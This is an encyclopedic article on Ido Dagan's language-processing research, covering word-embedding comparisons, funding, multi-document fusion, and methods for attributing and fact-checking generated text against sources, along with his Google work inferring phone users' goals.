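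The word2vec program draws its random words in proportion to their counts raised to the power 0.75, which makes rare words come up more often than they would with the raw counts. Levy and colleagues used the same exponent in P(c). In a toy corpus with only two neighbours, one counted 10,000 times and the other 16 times, the rare one's share is 0.16%. Raising the counts to the power 0.75 turns them into 1,000 and 8, and the rare one's share becomes 0.79%. Its P(c) is about five times as large, so its PMI with any word drops by the logarithm of five. This small change consistently improved the counting methods.

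The researchers scored the methods on six sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness, and on two sets of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" With the settings evened out, most of the gap disappeared. On the similarity tests, word2vec's average score was slightly below that of the SVD method when the programs used two or five neighbours on each side. On one set of analogies, word2vec beat the plain counting table by only 3.7 percentage points. The embeddings kept a clear lead on the other set, which tested grammatical analogies such as "good" to "better" and "rough" to "rougher".

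The paper undercut the general claim that learning embeddings beats counting, though it did not find the methods identical. On some tests, the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. Dagan's experiments with discarding rare word pairs in the 1990s had also suggested that settings matter. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because newer language models represent a word with different numbers depending on the sentence.

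### Funding and work on many texts at once

In 2019 Intel agreed to fund three years of joint research with the laboratory. The science website Hayadan put the sum at about 1.5 million shekels and called the laboratory the largest research group in Israel and the world leader in its field, without citing a source. Two Intel engineers worked in the laboratory, partly on joint papers. Intel wanted to know where AI research was heading so it could design suitable hardware. Goldberg pointed out that researchers mostly ran neural networks on Nvidia's processors and that language and images put different demands on a processor.

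The research was about combining information from many texts. If twenty articles report the same event, some repeat each other, some add details and some disagree. Companies such as Google organize facts in knowledge graphs, networks that link, say, a drug to its side effects. Dagan told Hayadan that such a graph covers a limited area, and that a computer should build one automatically for whatever the texts contain. One use would be to summarize research for scientists and doctors in fields where nobody can read everything.

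This work had begun before the grant, with collaborators abroad. In a 2017 paper listed in Bar-Ilan University's *Prof. Ido Dagan*, Dan Roth in the United States, Iryna Gurevych in Germany and the Bar-Ilan group proposed a way to merge statements from several texts. Their scheme groups mentions of the same person or event, then uses entailment to record which wording is more specific. If one report has "a man" and another has "a French tourist", the merged version can keep "a French tourist". The same year, Dagan worked with Yael Amsterdamer of Bar-Ilan on an interactive system for summarizing tweets about news events.

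A related idea was to represent a sentence as questions and answers. For "The company bought a rival in March", the questions would include "Who bought something?" and "When did someone buy something?" Ordinary speakers can read and check such pairs, which is harder with linguists' formal notations and practically impossible with the numbers inside a neural network. Dagan presented this approach in a 2022 talk at the University of Washington. There he also argued for breaking a task such as summarizing several documents into smaller steps, each with its own model, so that researchers could understand and control the system better than if one network did everything.

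Dagan and his student Avi Caciularu also used questions to train a model in *Peek Across* (2023), a paper with Matthew Peters and Arman Cohan of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They generated questions about an important sentence in one article and trained the model to answer them using other articles on the same subject. With Tom Hope and Doug Downey, also of the Allen Institute, Dagan's group built a tool that helps people sort items into clusters and arrange the clusters in a hierarchy.

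Intel helped pay for Dagan's research, as did IBM, Google, Thomson-Reuters, Bloomberg and Facebook, according to his biography at IT:U. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, funded joint projects between Dagan and Israeli companies, according to the University of Washington's announcement.

### University posts

Dagan was the founding director of Bar-Ilan's Data Science Institute, which the university set up in 2017 with national funding. By 2022 it had nearly 70 researchers from 11 departments. Its projects extend well beyond language, and one aims to link documents in the archives of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, to help identify victims whose names are still missing. Onn Shehory, who leads that project, was the institute's director by April 2024. Dagan remains on the core faculty, according to Bar-Ilan University's *Understanding the world through Data*.

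Dagan later chaired the computer science department, but he has probably given up that post. The IT:U biography that lists him as the current chair dates from May 2025 and was last changed that July. Klein now signs *Department Head's message* as head of the Department of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence, a name the department had only recently taken when Bar-Ilan University published *At the Forefront of the AI Revolution* (2026) in June. The message is undated, and somebody may have put the new name into an older text, so the change of chair is not certain.

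## Present research: checking generated text against its sources

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, give an example of a hallucination, a statement in machine-written text that its source does not support. A news report described a paraglider's fall on Slieve Gullion in Northern Ireland. A language model that summarized the report placed the fall in the Annalong Valley, 30 miles away, where the rescue team had been training. Because the summary was right about the fall itself, a reader would have to check the report to notice the error.

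Much of Dagan's recent work aims to make that check easier. It deals with grounded generation, in which a program writes from given source documents, and with attribution, which links each generated statement to the source text that supports it. Many systems already add citations, but a citation often points to a whole document, which readers must then search to check a single fact.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

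Models usually add citations while they write, or a separate program looks for support afterwards. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had the model select its supporting text before writing. The model first copies, word for word, the spans (continuous stretches of text) it will need. A program looks up each span in the sources and drops any it can't find, which keeps out invented quotations. The model then sorts the remaining spans into groups, each with the material for one sentence, and puts the groups in order. Finally, it writes one sentence from each group, and the group becomes that sentence's citation.

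The model's input also includes the sentences it has already written. In a test on 113 sentences, the researchers removed this earlier text from the input. About 30% of the sentences then connected less well to the text before them, often because the model handled words such as "he" or "it" worse.

Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with ALCE, an earlier method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used Google's Gemini model. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

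| Task and method | Cited text per sentence | Time to check | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ALCE | 844 tokens | 47 seconds | 89.3% |
| Summaries, Attribute First | 75 tokens | 22 seconds | 79.9% |
| Long answers, ALCE | 2,153 tokens | 59 seconds | 87.6% |
| Long answers, Attribute First | 48 tokens | 35 seconds | 94.4% |

Checking became much faster in both tasks, but in summaries about one sentence in five was not fully supported by its spans. Annotators marked 109 of these sentences as unsupported, though about 42% of the 109 had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the span or the one next to it. The method also needs several calls to the model, so it is slower and costs more to run.

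### Letting the reader ask

A sentence often contains several facts, and a reader may doubt only one of them. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader highlight that fact and ask for its source. In the paper's example, a model has answered the question "Should GMO food be labeled?" and the reader highlights the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". The same sentence also claims that labels could reduce confusion and distrust, but this reader doesn't need the separate article that supports that claim.

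The system first decontextualizes the highlighted words, which means rewriting them so they make sense on their own. Here "they" becomes "consumers", a word from the previous sentence. The system then looks for spans that support the rewritten statement, such as a passage about people's right to know what is in their food. Those spans must also show that the passage is about consumers, or the reader can't be sure it matches the statement.

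The researchers tried two ways of finding the spans. The first compared a language model's internal numerical representations of words and seldom found enough support. The second prompted a model to list the spans and did much better. The next table shows the results when the prompted model searched the full sources of an ordinary summary or answer, written without citations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split the texts into facts to imitate readers' highlights, and an entailment model judged whether the source text supported each decontextualized fact. The word counts exclude common words such as "the".

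| Text | What the reader gets | Content words to read | Facts judged supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Full sources | 1,682 | 84.5% |
| Summary | LAQuer spans | 32 | 49.7% |
| Long answer | Full sources | 4,637 | 71.0% |
| Long answer | LAQuer spans | 38 | 65.4% |

The full sources supported most of the facts that the spans did not, so the usual problem was that the spans left something out. For example, the model found the "issues" in a confirmation hearing but no span showing that the hearing was for the Supreme Court.

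The researchers also checked 20 examples of each kind by hand. Support fell from 91.5% to 39.0% in summaries and from 90.9% to 59.5% in long answers. The drop for long answers was about 31 points, compared with fewer than six when measured with the entailment model. The sample is small, but it makes the smaller figure doubtful.

Work from outside the laboratory also suggests that citations can be too short. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University cut long documents into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite the blocks as they wrote. They compared only statements that cited about the same total amount of text. The best citations usually came from blocks of four or eight sentences and never from the smallest blocks. In one comparison, the citation score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.37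 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. The answers were about as accurate either way.

Part of that score favours large blocks, because a block counts as relevant if anything in it supports the statement. The other part measures whether all the cited text together is enough, which gives large blocks no such advantage. Wang and colleagues suspect that single sentences separate a claim from the name or event it depends on, a problem much like the missing "Supreme Court". They did not test Attribute First or LAQuer, and they measured support rather than readers' time. A system could perhaps get both benefits by showing the whole paragraph with the short span highlighted.

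### Finding the part that is wrong

Once readers have the right passage, they must still decide whether it supports the statement and, if not, which part is wrong. Cattan and colleagues developed QASemConsistency for this task, and TACL published their paper in 2026. The method represents a sentence as question-answer pairs, an idea from the laboratory's earlier work. Each pair covers one relation between a predicate (a word for an action, event or state) and an argument (such as who took part or when it happened). A person or a program then checks each pair against the source.

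One of their examples is a news report about a man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Tests showed that he had measles, but a post-mortem examination could not establish whether it killed him. An inquest was due to open the following Tuesday. In the model's summary, the man died of measles, the inquest has already opened, and the examination failed to find out how he caught the disease. These are some of the pairs from the summary:

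| Question | Answer in the summary | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Who died? | A man | Yes |
| How did someone die? | From measles | No |
| What did someone get? | Measles | Yes |
| What has been opened? | An inquest | No |
| What failed to do something? | A post-mortem examination | Yes |
| What did it fail to do? | Establish how he got the illness | No |

An older method, FActScore, splits text into short claims such as "The man died of measles". It marks this claim as unsupported without showing whether the death or its cause is the mistake. Checking question-answer pairs shows that the source supports the death but not the cause. The overall score is the share of pairs that the source supports. Cattan and colleagues score the summary containing this claim 7 out of 12 using question-answer pairs, compared with 1 out of 5 using FActScore's claims.

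The researchers collected judgements on 3,098 pairs from news summaries, short biographies and AI search engine answers. Three trained crowd workers judged each pair. They could use common knowledge, but only together with the source. For example, a report that boiling water spilled on Max's hand supports the statement that water above 80 degrees Celsius spilled on his hand, but not the statement that water boils at 100 degrees, because a reader knows that without the report. The same difficulty had arisen in the first entailment challenge with the pair about Yemen's language.

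Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was 0.72 for the summaries, just under 0.8 for the biographies and 0.67 for the search answers. Earlier researchers who asked people to mark unsupported words in summaries had reached only 0.35. Ten of the 74 news summaries had passed the earlier annotators' word-by-word check but contained pairs that the new annotators rejected, and on a closer look seven of the ten did have errors. In one, the United States had suspended talks to "broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but the talks described in the source were meant to sustain one.

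Programs did worse than people. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on the summaries, 82.4% on the biographies and 79.2% on the search answers. This measure averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported pairs, so guessing would give 50%. MiniCheck, a far smaller model trained for entailment, came within about five points of GPT-4o on all three. Even 80% is low for this purpose, because an average sentence produces about six pairs. If the errors were independent, a program that was right 80% of the time would label all six pairs correctly in only about a quarter of sentences.

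The method also depends on the program that writes the questions, which covered verbs and event nouns such as "examination" but missed much of what other nouns express. *QA-Noun* (Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues, 2025) added nine question templates for nouns. All the work on these representations was in English until *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (Davidov, Dagan and others, 2026) used translation to extend the verb and noun questions to other languages.

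### Putting the most useful evidence first

If LAQuer shows too little evidence, the reader can't reach a verdict, and if it shows too much, it wastes the reader's time. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, avoid having to set an amount by ranking all the candidate sentences and letting the reader stop at any point. Oren Glickman, Dagan's partner in the first entailment challenge, co-wrote the paper.

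Their example is the claim that "Telos" was an album by a band that formed in New York City. The top sentence in the ranking identifies "Telos" as an album by the band Forevermore, and the third gives Indianapolis as the place where Forevermore formed. Those two sentences refute the claim, but the reader has to get past the second to reach the third. The score for a ranking is

score = 1 / (r − r* + 1)

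Here r is the number of sentences the reader reads before having enough evidence, and r* is the minimum needed. With r = 3 and r* = 2, the score is 0.5. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking with two unnecessary sentences scores 1/3.

Alt and colleagues tested this on 1,000 claims from three fact-checking collections. Asking GPT-4o to rank all the sentences at once gave an average score of 0.69. Asking it to choose one sentence at a time, given those already chosen, raised the score to 0.75, since the model could then look for what was still missing. With this approach, claims that needed one sentence scored 0.94, but those that needed three or more scored 0.51. On half of the claims, OpenAI's o3 reached 0.88, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o.

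An entailment model came last, with 0.31, behind even a program that only measured how similar each sentence was to the claim. Entailment models usually learn from single sentences paired with a hypothesis. The sentence about Indianapolis neither supports nor refutes the claim about "Telos" until the reader knows which band made the album, so a model that scores each sentence separately has little basis for ranking it near the top. This limits the use of the entailment task in its original form, although a model can still test the two sentences together.

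The researchers also ran a study with five participants and 100 claims, comparing GPT-4o's ranking with a fixed selection of sentences that a model chose using a version of the LAQuer prompt.

| Result | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Readers needed at least 1.88 sentences on average, so with the ranking they read only 0.6 more than necessary. Most of the difference in correct verdicts came from readers who couldn't decide. They could keep reading with the ranking but not with the fixed selection. The difference therefore reflects both good ordering and access to the remaining sentences, and the study can't separate the two effects.

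All five participants were computer science undergraduates at the researchers' institution, so the results may not carry over to other readers. The claims were short, and the researchers excluded those that annotators had marked as having too little evidence for a verdict. Many hallucinations are claims of that kind, and a reader would have to read the whole list to learn that nothing in it supports them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably rank the evidence better.

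Sources can also contradict each other, which the ranking study did not test. In *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025), Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues built a set of questions with several possible answers, some of which conflict. A model had to find all the answers and identify the conflicting pairs. The eight leading models they tested handled many of the conflicts poorly.

### Inferring what a phone user wants

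At Google, Dagan has worked on programs that infer a person's aim from a series of screens and taps. An assistant that recognizes a flight booking could offer to find a hotel for the same dates. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) found that people's descriptions matched the real goal in 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions, compared with 58% and 59% for the best models. *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (Kahlon, Galgani and colleagues, 2025) studied when an assistant should stop and ask, as when someone wants to cancel tomorrow's meeting and the calendar has two. In *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), a small model summarizes each screen and then infers the aim from the summaries. At first the model invented details in the second step, because the training answers contained facts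 that the summaries lacked. Removing those facts from the answers reduced the problem. On web tasks the small model scored 0.752, slightly above the 0.730 of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on phone tasks the two were about level. *Small models, big results* (Cohen and Halpern, 2026), a post on Google's research site, explains that a model small enough to run on the phone need not send private screens to a server. The 2025 paper of the same name also calls for "extreme care" in developing agents that act on their own, but this is a joint statement by eight authors. Dagan's profiles at Bar-Ilan University and IT:U give no personal view on AI risk or regulation.
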